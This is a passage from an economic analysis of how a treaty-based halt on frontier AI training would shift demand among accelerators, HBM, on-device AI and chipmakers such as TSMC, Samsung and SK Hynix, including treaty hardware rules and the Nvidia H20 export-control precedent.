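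The electricity bill alone would not rule out the older process. An Ironwood uses about 1 kilowatt, which costs 8 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using 30% more electricity would add 2.4 cents to an hourly cost of $1.03. A chip maker could offset this with a slightly lower price.

A shortage of power is a much bigger obstacle. If a data centre already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, chips that need 30% more power for the same work would reduce its output by 23%. The owner would lose the revenue from that output but still have to pay for the building and the connection. Such an owner will usually pay extra for chips made with the newest process.

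A halt would free some power by leaving training chips idle. But that would help older processes only if owners bought new chips while they still had idle ones. By the time inference filled the idle chips, power could be scarce again. A fall in orders would also leave TSMC with spare capacity at 3 nanometres, which it might cut prices to fill.

An owner with spare power has the most reason to choose chips made on an older process, especially if the chips would sit idle much of the time. For chips that run day and night, the savings on wafers would have to be large to offset the extra power use. The most promising designs save more power through their structure than the older process wastes, as Taalas's does by not moving parameters.

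### Which suppliers a switch would affect

The next table compares the main chips.

| Chip | Foundry and process | Main memory | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | TSMC, 3 nm | 288 GB HBM4 | CoWoS or similar |
| AMD MI455X | TSMC, 2 and 3 nm | 432 GB HBM4 | CoWoS or similar |
| Google Ironwood | TSMC, 3 nm | 192 GB HBM3E | CoWoS or similar |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | TSMC, 3 nm | 216 GB HBM3E | CoWoS or similar |
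| Google TPU 8i (inference) | TSMC, 3 nm | 288 GB HBM3E | CoWoS or similar |
| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC, 3 nm | 144 GB HBM3E | CoWoS or similar |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | TSMC, 3 nm | 216 GB HBM3E | CoWoS or similar |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | Samsung, 4 nm | 0.5 GB SRAM | None for HBM |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC, 5 nm | 44 GB SRAM | None for HBM |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC, 6 nm | Mask ROM and some SRAM | None |

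A buyer who replaced Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs would still rely on mostly the same manufacturers. TSMC would still make the processors and join them to the memory, and the same three companies would compete to supply the HBM. Epoch AI counts TPUs and Trainium chips as drawing on the same supplies of advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS as Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The sale would go to Google and Broadcom instead of Nvidia. If the buyer chose Trainium, some of the design work would go to the American company Marvell or the Taiwanese company Alchip.

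The amount of HBM sold could even rise if buyers switched from GPUs to TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the TPU 8i performs as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU or better, but it reads memory at 8.6 terabytes a second, less than half of Rubin's speed. A buyer who needed the same total bandwidth would replace each Rubin GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM, with 2.2 TPUs, which have 643 gigabytes between them. If capacity mattered more than bandwidth, one TPU would replace one GPU and the amount of HBM would stay the same. The TPU uses HBM3E, an older generation than Rubin's HBM4, so memory makers' revenue wouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to the amount sold.

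The Groq 3 LPU has almost the opposite effect. Nvidia keeps the customer, but Samsung makes the chip instead of TSMC, and there is no HBM to supply or package. In the earlier example of a site with a fixed power supply, TSMC would make about a third fewer GPUs. Samsung would lose some HBM sales but gain foundry orders.

If buyers switched to Cerebras or Taalas chips, TSMC would still make the chips but would no longer package HBM, and the memory makers would lose the HBM sales. TSMC's orders would also move from its 3-nanometre factories to older ones. Switching to an accelerator that kept HBM but used an older TSMC process would have a smaller effect. The buyer would still need the same memory and packaging, and TSMC would just make the processor on a different production line.

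## Would AI work move to phones, computers and other small devices?

Phones, laptops and some cars already run small language models on their own processors. If a halt moved more inference onto such devices, companies that sell phone parts could win some of the business that accelerator makers lost. Ma and Patterson call HBM infeasible in phones, which have no room for it, so the memory makers would sell ordinary DRAM instead.

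### What current devices can run

When a device runs a model for one user, memory limits its speed, as in any decode. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) gives the approximate formula

time per token = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth.

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each takes up 4 gigabytes. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a processor for expensive Android phones, supports up to 24 gigabytes of LPDDR5X-9600 memory, according to Jon Peddie Research. With the 64 data lines usual in such phones, that memory can supply about 77 gigabytes a second. The phone could therefore generate at most

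77 ÷ 4 ≈ 19 tokens a second,

which is faster than most people read. The table applies the same formula to other devices. The bandwidth of the desktop processor comes from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Top speed, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop computer | Often 16–32 GB | 50 GB/s | 13 tokens/s |
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Up to 24 GB | 77 GB/s | 19 tokens/s |
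| iPad Pro with M5 chip | 12 or 16 GB | 153 GB/s | 38 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor (for cars) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 68 tokens/s |
| Laptop with Apple M4 Max | Up to 128 GB | 400 GB/s | 100 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower than the formula's limit. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) measured 466 tokens a second on the iPad Pro for a model with 0.3 billion parameters, while the formula gives a limit of about 1,000 at 4 bits per parameter. Very small models spend a larger share of their time on steps the formula leaves out, so an 8-billion-parameter model should come closer to its limit.

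Qualcomm advertises up to 220 tokens a second for its phone chip without saying which AI model it ran. The phone can read 77 gigabytes a second from memory, so at that speed it could read only 0.35 gigabytes per token. That suggests a model with fewer than a billion parameters, or software that produces several tokens each time it reads the model.

Mixture-of-experts models suit devices better, if they fit in memory. Qualcomm says one phone app can load OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token. At 4 bits, the model needs more than 10 gigabytes of memory, but the phone reads less than 2 gigabytes per token, so it could reach about 40 tokens a second. Few phones have enough memory. MacTech (2026) quotes the research firm Counterpoint as saying that 12 gigabytes is becoming standard in high-end phones, and the operating system and other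 apps need part of that.

Long tasks are much harder for a phone. With Llama 3.1 8B's KV cache, a 32,000-token conversation would use more than 4 gigabytes of extra memory and halve the speed. Reading a long prompt is also slow. The MNN report's test phone, which had a slightly cheaper Snapdragon, processed 3,403 prompt tokens a second with the 0.3-billion-parameter model. If speed falls in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 13 minutes to read 100,000 tokens of code.

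A reasoning model that wrote 35,000 tokens before answering would take half an hour at 19 tokens a second, and would also run down the battery. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found in phone tests that the energy use of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, was in line with its size and memory traffic. By Ma and Patterson's approximate figures for LPDDR5 memory, reading 77 gigabytes a second takes about 4.5 watts. Reading at that rate for half an hour would use about a tenth of a 20-watt-hour battery, roughly the size of the iPhone 18 Pro Max's, before counting the processor.

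Phones are therefore best at short jobs such as summarising a message or drafting a reply. Laptops can do more. A car's computer has more memory than a phone but needs much of its capacity for driving.

### The cost of serving one person

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which argues for running AI locally, compares an Apple M4 Max with an H100, each running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits for a single user. The M4 Max generates 10 to 11 tokens a second. The H100 generates about 90, but it costs 20 times as much as the Apple device and draws 40 times the power. On these figures, the Apple device generates more than twice as many tokens per dollar.

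But data centres rarely give one person a whole H100. In the earlier example with short conversations, eight H100s served a 70-billion-parameter model to 295 users, and each chip generated about 1,850 tokens a second. Each H100 was about 176 times as fast as the Apple device for 20 times the price, so it generated nearly nine times as many tokens per dollar. It would also generate more than four times as many tokens per watt. The real advantage would be smaller because the example assumes full rated speed, but a personal device sits idle for most of the day, which lowers its output per dollar.

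*Separating Intelligence from Inference* concludes that consumer hardware could already handle 70% to 80% of companies' inference. Even if smaller models were good enough for all that work, most of it would still be cheaper to run on shared chips.

For a phone, a fairer comparison counts only the memory added to run the model, because the owner would have bought the phone anyway. The analysis firm TechInsights projected in June 2026 that the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone 18 Pro could cost Apple $145, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Could Start at $1,399 Amid Price Hikes* (2026). At that price, 4 gigabytes cost about $48. If the phone generated 19 tokens a second for an hour every day, it would write 75 million tokens in three years, at a memory cost of

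$48 ÷ 75 = 64 cents per million tokens.

Taalas estimates that a fully used B200 generates a million tokens for 3.79 cents with a model of the same size. The phone's memory alone would cost 17 times as much, and most people would use the model for far less than an hour a day.

If a phone already has spare memory, running a model on it costs only a little electricity, which the phone's owner pays for instead of the app's developer. That gives developers a good reason to move small jobs onto phones, with or without a halt. Some users also prefer local models because their data stays on the device.

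### How a halt could favour devices

A halt would allow small models to keep improving after the largest had stopped. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train a 0.3-billion-parameter model on 5.6 trillion tokens without reporting it. With permission, the developer could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens. If small models became good enough for work that now needs a large one, some of that work could move to phones, computers and other small devices.

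The threshold would limit this progress, however. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 8B model on about 36 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already more than the MIRI draft would permit. Developers also often train small models on answers from larger ones, which would no longer improve. Better small models could just as easily run in data centres, where they would be cheaper to serve.

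Small devices would also avoid inspection, since the draft would exempt computers with a combined capacity of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. An ordinary desktop processor does about a trillion operations a second, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, so nearly 16,000 of them would have to work together to reach that limit. But most users would have no reason to avoid monitored data centres, because inference would remain legal there.

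A company that wanted to avoid inspectors would probably buy a small server. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits has 500 gigabytes of parameters, more than any phone or ordinary laptop could hold. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, enough for the model with plenty of room for caches. Phones and laptops would appeal more if governments later restricted inference in data centres, but their owners would still have to accept much smaller models.

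### The memory shortage

Devices became more expensive in 2026 because data centres were competing with device makers for memory. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. Phone shipments fell to 255.3 million in the third quarter, and IDC expects no recovery before 2028. *SK Hynix supplier talks show AI memory boom shifting pricing power* (Li, 2026) describes the same cost pressure on computers and cars.

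Rising memory prices have hit cheap phones hardest. Memory went from 20% to 54% of the cost of parts in a low-end phone in a year, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* (황, 2026). Phone makers have responded partly by putting less memory in some models, according to Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Most high-end phones have the same amount of memory as in 2025, which has slowed the growth in memory that on-device AI needs.

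A halt could reverse this if orders for accelerators fell, because memory makers could use more of their factories for phone DRAM and prices would drop. TechInsights estimates that Apple paid only $39 for the 12 gigabytes in the previous iPhone Pro. At that price, the extra memory in the example above would cost 17 cents per million tokens, still more than four times the cost on a shared B200. But if inference grew fast enough to use the accelerators freed from training within months, the shortage might hardly ease before data centres started buying again.

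### Could phones replace lost data-centre sales?

The next table compares the main parts of an iPhone 18 Pro with those of a Rubin GPU. The phone's memory prices are the TechInsights projections. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) finds that DRAM now costs more than the processor in premium phones, so the table uses an assumed $140 for the processor. The $2,500 for making and packaging Rubin's processor is also an assumption.

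The table prices HBM at the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, which 황 gives as $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. HBM contract prices may differ a lot from this average. The table also includes each GPU's share of the LPDDR5X in its rack, at the same price per gigabyte as the phone's memory.

| Part | iPhone 18 Pro | Rubin GPU and its share of rack memory |
|---|---|---|
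| HBM | – | 288 GB, $4,400 |
| LPDDR | 12 GB, $145 | 750 GB, $9,000 |
| Flash | 256 GB, $51 | Not counted |
| Processor | $140 | $2,500, including packaging |
| Total | About $340 | About $15,900 |

By this estimate, suppliers would have to sell parts for about 47 extra phones to make up for one lost GPU.

If the stock of accelerators tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, owners bought about 40 million H100-equivalents that year and ended it with about 60 million. If inference grew by only 20% a year, they would buy 12 million a year once they had put their idle chips to use. The difference of 28 million H100-equivalents is about 7 million Rubin GPUs, with parts worth roughly $110 billion.

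Replacing those sales would take about 330 million extra high-end phones a year. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the world buys only about 1 billion phones of all kinds a year. People are also keeping their phones longer because prices have risen, according to IDC.

Phone makers could more plausibly add memory to phones that people would buy anyway. If a quarter of all phones had 4 gigabytes more, the extra DRAM would be worth about $12 billion a year, or 11% of the lost data-centre sales. Even if every phone had 4 gigabytes more, the extra DRAM would replace less than half of those sales. These figures use the high memory prices of 2026, and lower prices would reduce both the lost data-centre sales and the gain from phones.

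A move to devices would increase sales of LPDDR, flash and mobile processors, but sales of flash and processors would rise little unless people bought more devices. Storing a 4-gigabyte model takes only about 80 cents' worth of flash. Adding memory to a phone doesn't require another processor, and *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (Wang, 2026) reports a Counterpoint forecast that shipments of phone processors will fall 14% in 2026.

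On-device AI could raise LPDDR sales the most, but data centres also buy a great deal of LPDDR. In this example, a quarter of the world's phones would take about 1 million extra terabytes of LPDDR a year, while the 7 million missing GPUs would have come with more than 5 million. LPDDR sales would therefore fall unless devices added far more memory or inference in data centres grew faster than 20% a year.

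## How would the rules of a halt decide which chips could be sold?

A halt agreement could favour some chips and block others, so buyers would not choose on cost, speed and power alone. Besides its limits on training, the MIRI draft has four articles on hardware, which would regulate where owners keep chips, how many chips factories make, how the chips run and what new ones engineers design. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write, and some could matter a great deal to a supplier.

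### Where owners could keep their chips

Article V would require owners to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s at a declared site, open to inspectors. They would have 120 days to comply. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three standard eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit.

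Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, so this article would hardly affect which chips they bought. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would also have to keep the number of sites low enough for inspectors to cover. Manufacturers would therefore sell fewer small servers to universities and companies and more racks to cloud providers.

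For clusters below the limit, the choice of chip matters more. The draft measures capacity by total processing performance (TPP), a figure that American export rules also use:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit for a cluster is 253,440. Memory doesn't count towards this limit. The table shows how many chips of each kind an owner could keep outside inspected sites.

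| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed | Their total HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 107 | 10,272 GB |
| Google TPU 8i | about 40,400 | 6 | 1,728 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 1 | 288 GB |

The H20, a chip with weak arithmetic and strong memory that Nvidia designed for China, does best by this measure. The single Rubin GPU allowed could not hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. These figures use the precision that gives each chip its highest TPP. The draft also defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, which would allow three Rubins. The two definitions give the same result for the H100 but not for newer chips, so negotiators would have to choose one.

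Scher and colleagues acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters for training but consider arithmetic speed more important. Basing the limit on arithmetic speed happens to suit inference, because a small buyer could own plenty of memory without inspections. But the effect on suppliers would be modest, since most accelerators go to data centres far above the limit.

### How many chips factories could make

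Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to its declared site. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the plants that make HBM and processor dies, then continuing through packaging, testing and server assembly. Any factory the inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the processors. The draft proposes a separate arrangement, like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

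Member countries could normally sell finished chips to each other. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can keep supplying chips for many years. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy chips or the machines. Their companies could still rent chips in member countries, so some of their demand would move to cloud providers.

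The United States and China could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, to stop any country from building up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth. If chips lasted five years, replacing a fifth of the roughly 60 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2026 would take 12 million a year, and growth of 5% would add 3 million. Even if inference demand was booming, output would be limited to 15 million a year, less than half of the 40 million that owners bought in 2026 by the earlier estimate.

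The draft doesn't specify the unit for this cap. If it limited the number of chips, manufacturers would want to make each one as valuable as possible, probably by adding as much memory as fits. When Japan limited the number of cars it exported to America in 1981, its car makers similarly shipped larger and better-equipped models. If the cap limited total arithmetic speed, designers could add memory without using any of their quota. A quota filled with chips like Google's TPU 8i would then include 66% more HBM than one filled with chips like its training counterpart, the TPU 8t.

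### Which chips count as AI chips

A cap also requires a definition of AI chips. The draft defines them as chips designed mainly for AI, whether for training or inference, and its examples include GPUs, TPUs and NPUs. NPUs are the AI processors in phones and laptops, so read literally, the definition would cover nearly every new phone. Scher and colleagues expect few such problems in practice, because inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

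That description fits Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It fits the Groq 3 LPU, the Cerebras wafer and the Taalas HC1 poorly because they have no HBM, and Qualcomm's AI200 poorly because it uses the same kind of memory as a phone. Inspectors at HBM plants would never see these products. Inspectors would also have to cover more processor factories than the two or three that Scher and colleagues have in mind, since Samsung makes the LPU and TSMC makes the HC1 on an older process. Some processors built for purposes other than AI also have HBM, such as Fujitsu's A64FX, a processor for scientific supercomputers, which has 32 gigabytes of it.

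If the annex defined the chips it covers by their HBM, buyers would have a reason to prefer chips without it, because those chips would avoid the tracking and the cap. If it used arithmetic speed instead, as the cluster limit does, it would favour chips with a lot of HBM. Negotiators haven't yet written the definition, so the article could either raise or lower HBM sales.

### How fast the chips could run

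Article VII would allow the coalition's technical body to restrict how chips operate at declared sites, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from prohibited training. The body could limit the chips' arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision, as well as the links between them. The draft gives no values for these limits. The next table shows how two of them would affect H100s, using the earlier examples with Llama 3 70B.

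| Limit | Large training run | Prefill, 4,000-token prompt | Decode, 295 short conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the arithmetic speed | About half as fast | About half as fast | No change |
| Half the memory bandwidth | Little change | Little change | Half as fast |

A limit on arithmetic fits the treaty's purpose fairly well. In this example, regulators could remove almost three-quarters of the chips' arithmetic speed before decode slowed down, although users with long prompts would wait longer for an answer to begin.

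A limit on memory bandwidth would mostly slow decode, which the halt permits. An operator whose chips ran at half the bandwidth would need twice as many to serve the same customers, so HBM makers might sell more. A stricter limit of 2 terabytes a second could reduce HBM sales, because HBM would be no faster than the cheaper GDDR7 memory in the original Rubin CPX. The Groq 3 LPU, which reads its SRAM at 150 terabytes a second, would also lose its main advantage.

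A limit on precision is meant to distinguish AI from other computing, such as scientific work that needs 64-bit numbers. It would probably matter most at sites whose owners say they do no AI. If it also forced operators to run models at 16 bits instead of 4, a trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 500, or seven Rubin GPUs instead of two.

If inspectors couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Buyers would therefore value chips with secure monitoring built in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that developing such chips and replacing most of the existing stock would take two to five years, while adding a secure processor to existing servers would take one to three. Chip makers would get many orders if the chips were replaced, but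 very little business if existing servers were modified instead.

### Fast links within a group, slow links outside it

MIRI gives links between chips as an example of what the technical body might restrict, and Scher and Thiergart have worked out this option in the most detail. They propose dividing a data centre into groups of chips, with the usual fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A group could still serve customers, because prompts and answers are short pieces of text, but a large training run would be impractically slow because it needs fast links across the whole cluster.

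Their example uses groups of 128 H100s and Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Training it across several groups in the usual way would require each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, a group needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. The limit can be set anywhere between these two rates, and Scher and Thiergart suggest 125 kilobytes a second as an illustration. Loading the model at that rate would take about 75 days, so the equipment would also need a faster setting for occasional use under supervision.

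Scher and Thiergart rate this plan as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to anyone's code or models. The main caveats are that the limits would have to change as training methods changed, some security problems remain unsolved, and models that produce images or video might need faster links. Operators might have to give up image and video services or accept extra oversight for them.

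The plan restricts the network rather than the chips, which is attractive to chip suppliers. Owners could keep their existing accelerators and would mainly stop buying the switches and cables that connect thousands of them.

The size of the groups could still affect which chips sold well. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has fewer than 128 chips, but at 16 bits it does arithmetic as fast as about 290 H100s. If regulators measured groups by speed, they would have to split the rack. A limit on the number of chips would be a problem for Nvidia's combination of LPUs and GPUs, because one rack of each together contain 328 chips. It would also be a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which run best on large groups.

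Slow links would also make it impractical to move KV caches between groups. Llama 3 70B's cache for a 4,096-token conversation is 1.3 gigabytes, which would take about three hours to send at 125 kilobytes a second. Even a cache as compact as Kimi K3's would take nearly eight minutes. Operators who now run prefill and decode on separate sets of machines would have to put both in every group, and they could no longer store idle caches on drives elsewhere in the building. They would probably buy more DRAM and flash for each rack instead.

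### Which new designs engineers could develop

Article VIII would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. A research division would classify such work as either banned or controlled, and engineers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Scher and colleagues worry that more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity.

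The same efficiency would help anyone running models legally. Many products that could make inference cheaper, such as high-bandwidth flash, Taalas's second chip and the new Rubin CPX, were still unfinished in late 2026. A ban could stop them, and buyers would continue with the GPUs and TPUs already on sale, nearly all of which use HBM.

Owners would also have less reason to replace chips that still worked, because no better ones would be coming. If the average chip stayed in use for eight years instead of five, replacing a stock of 60 million H100-equivalents would take 7.5 million a year instead of 12 million. Custom chips already in production would stay competitive for longer.

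The notes to Article VIII extend the restrictions to some research on algorithms for inference. The article covers only research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, so the research division would have to decide whether it covered work on, for example, a more compact KV cache. If it did, operators would not get some of the memory savings that would otherwise reduce HBM sales.

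Research controls could even block work that would help the treaty's own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart want chips that can run models but can't practically train them, since inspectors could then worry much less about how owners used them. They warn that such chips may be effectively impossible to secure against a determined government, and that development and testing alone would take at least two years. Engineers could do that work only if the research division classified it as controlled rather than banned.

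### The precedent of Nvidia's H20

Chip designers have already adapted products to rules of this kind. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links but no loss of arithmetic speed. In 2023 the government dropped the test for link speed and tightened the limits on arithmetic, including how much a chip could do per unit of area. Nvidia's next main product for China, the H20, had much weaker arithmetic but faster links, at 900 gigabytes a second compared with the A800's 400, as Guru3D reported.

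The H20 has slightly more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster. The table compares the two chips, again assuming Llama 3 70B at 16 bits and full rated speed.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion |
| HBM | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Prefill of 4,000 tokens, two chips | 0.28 s | 1.9 s |
| Decode, 295 conversations of 4,096 tokens, eight chips | 14,800 tokens/s | 8,500 tokens/s |
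| Decode, as many 131,072-token conversations as fit, eight chips | 480 tokens/s | 600 tokens/s |

SemiAnalysis put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. The calculation above gives a similar lead for long conversations, but the H20 falls well behind when it serves many short ones, because its arithmetic speed then limits it. If a halt limited chips' arithmetic speed, suppliers might therefore sell chips that were excellent for only some kinds of inference and poor for others.

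The H20 sold well until the rule changed again on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two, according to a filing by NVIDIA (2025). Regulators were now restricting the features that made the H20 good at inference, rather than arithmetic performance.

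Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, before the new requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the stock "inventory that cannot be sold or repurposed" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Nvidia could not reduce the chip's capabilities any further to comply, according to *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*.

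In July the government signalled that it might allow sales after all (Fortune, 2025), but the market barely recovered. By November Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of its accounts.

A treaty's rules could also change suddenly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. A company that designed a chip to fit just inside a limit could be left with stock it couldn't sell.

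The comparison is weak partly because the export rules closed one market, and Nvidia could grow elsewhere. Its revenue had more than doubled to $96.2 billion by the quarter ending in July 2026, and it assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China in its forecast for the next quarter. A worldwide halt would leave no unrestricted market of comparable size. Sales of the H20, like Huawei's sales in China, are also weak evidence of what buyers would want if they could choose freely.

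The export rules also restricted who could buy a chip far more than how the buyer used it. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said one buyer had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The MIRI draft relies mainly on inspecting how owners use their chips, so a large operator could keep buying ordinary GPUs for inference unless the technical body limited the chips' speed. Chips like the H20 would appeal most to owners below the cluster limit, or to everyone if a production cap counted only arithmetic performance.

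Nvidia's charge covered purchase commitments as well as finished stock, so the company absorbed part of a loss that could otherwise have fallen on its suppliers. In a halt, how much such commitments would protect memory makers and chip factories would depend on how far ahead their customers had ordered and whether those customers could still pay.

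## What would the change in mix do to Taiwan and South Korea?

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the silicon in AI accelerators, and all three earned record profits in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's profits came mostly from selling more advanced chips, while profits at the two Korean companies came mostly from higher memory prices. The same change in orders could therefore affect Taiwan and South Korea differently.

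### What TSMC sells

TSMC's sales reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter (张 2026, *台积电法说会*), 41% higher than a year earlier (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). The table shows each process's share of TSMC's wafer sales. The second-quarter figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Process | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
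|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 11% | 10% |
| Older | 23% | 21% |

TSMC counts accelerators as high-performance computing, which made up 68% of its third-quarter sales, compared with 21% for smartphones. But high-performance computing also includes networking chips and processors for ordinary servers, and the quarterly results don't give separate figures for each.

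Accelerators make up roughly 14% to 23% of TSMC's 2026 sales, by an estimate from the earlier figures. Those sales come to about $176 billion if the fourth quarter meets TSMC's forecast. Owners bought about 40 million H100-equivalents that year. If all of those were Rubin GPUs, which each count as four H100s, and TSMC earned the $2,500 per GPU assumed earlier, accelerators brought in $25 billion, or 14% of sales. If all of them were Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, at roughly 2.5 H100s each, accelerators brought in $40 billion, or 23%.

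The examples below assume that accelerators provide 20% of TSMC's sales and that packaging provides a fifth of what TSMC earns on each accelerator. Accelerators' share of sales is probably rising. TSMC predicted in January that accelerator sales would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year over five years, and in July it said growth would be even stronger. It expects its total sales to grow by about 44% in 2026.

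### Custom chips and chips without HBM

TSMC makes most custom chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so it would not lose wafer or packaging sales if buyers switched from GPUs to custom chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that GPUs, custom accelerators and CPUs (ordinary central processors) were all made at TSMC on similar leading-edge processes. TSMC could sell more wafers if buyers needed two of Google's inference chips to match the memory bandwidth of one Rubin GPU.

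AI agents run a lot of ordinary software, which has also increased demand for CPUs. If a halt shifted spending from accelerators to CPUs, TSMC would keep most of the wafer sales, since nearly all CPU designers are its customers. It would lose some packaging work, because most CPUs don't need to be packaged with HBM.

A switch to accelerators without HBM would directly cut packaging sales. Whether this would hurt TSMC depends on how busy its packaging lines are. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel, because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

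Suppose TSMC can make processors for 130 accelerators in the time it takes to package 100. If buyers of the other 30 switched to chips without HBM, TSMC could sell wafers for all 130 and its packaging lines would stay full. But if a halt cut orders to 80, and 30 of those were for chips without HBM, TSMC would package only 50, leaving half its packaging capacity idle. Intel would also be competing for the remaining work.

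TSMC's total sales would still fall by only about 1.3% if a third of accelerators lost their HBM but TSMC went on making the processors. The loss would be concentrated in its packaging plants. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. Between 10% and 20% of that, or $6 billion to $13 billion, was for packaging, testing, masks and other items, including packaging machines that can't make wafers.

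### Older processes and small devices

If chips moved to older processes, TSMC would sell each wafer for less but sell more wafers for the same circuits. In the earlier example of a chip designed for decode, the arithmetic circuits would take up 40% as much area as Rubin's at 7 nanometres but 14% as much at 3. The buyer would therefore save money on these circuits only if a 7-nanometre wafer cost less than 35% as much as a 3-nanometre one.

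If it cost 30% as much, TSMC would earn 12% of what it earns from Rubin's arithmetic circuits, compared with 14% if the buyer stayed at 3 nanometres. Nearly all the loss would come from the buyer wanting less arithmetic. SRAM is no smaller at 3 nanometres than at 5, so for SRAM TSMC would lose the full price difference between the two kinds of wafer.

TSMC would also have spare capacity in factories built for newer processes than buyers wanted. It has been converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, though it can share some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It also plans to start production at four new 3-nanometre factories: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. A factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so if buyers left the newest processes, TSMC's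 profit would fall by a larger percentage than its sales. Even with strong demand, TSMC expected the start of 2-nanometre production to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026.

A halt would not increase sales of chips made on much older processes. According to Wei, the only real shortages among these chips are of power-management chips and sensors, partly because AI data centres need so many of them. If companies built fewer data centres, sales of both would fall too.

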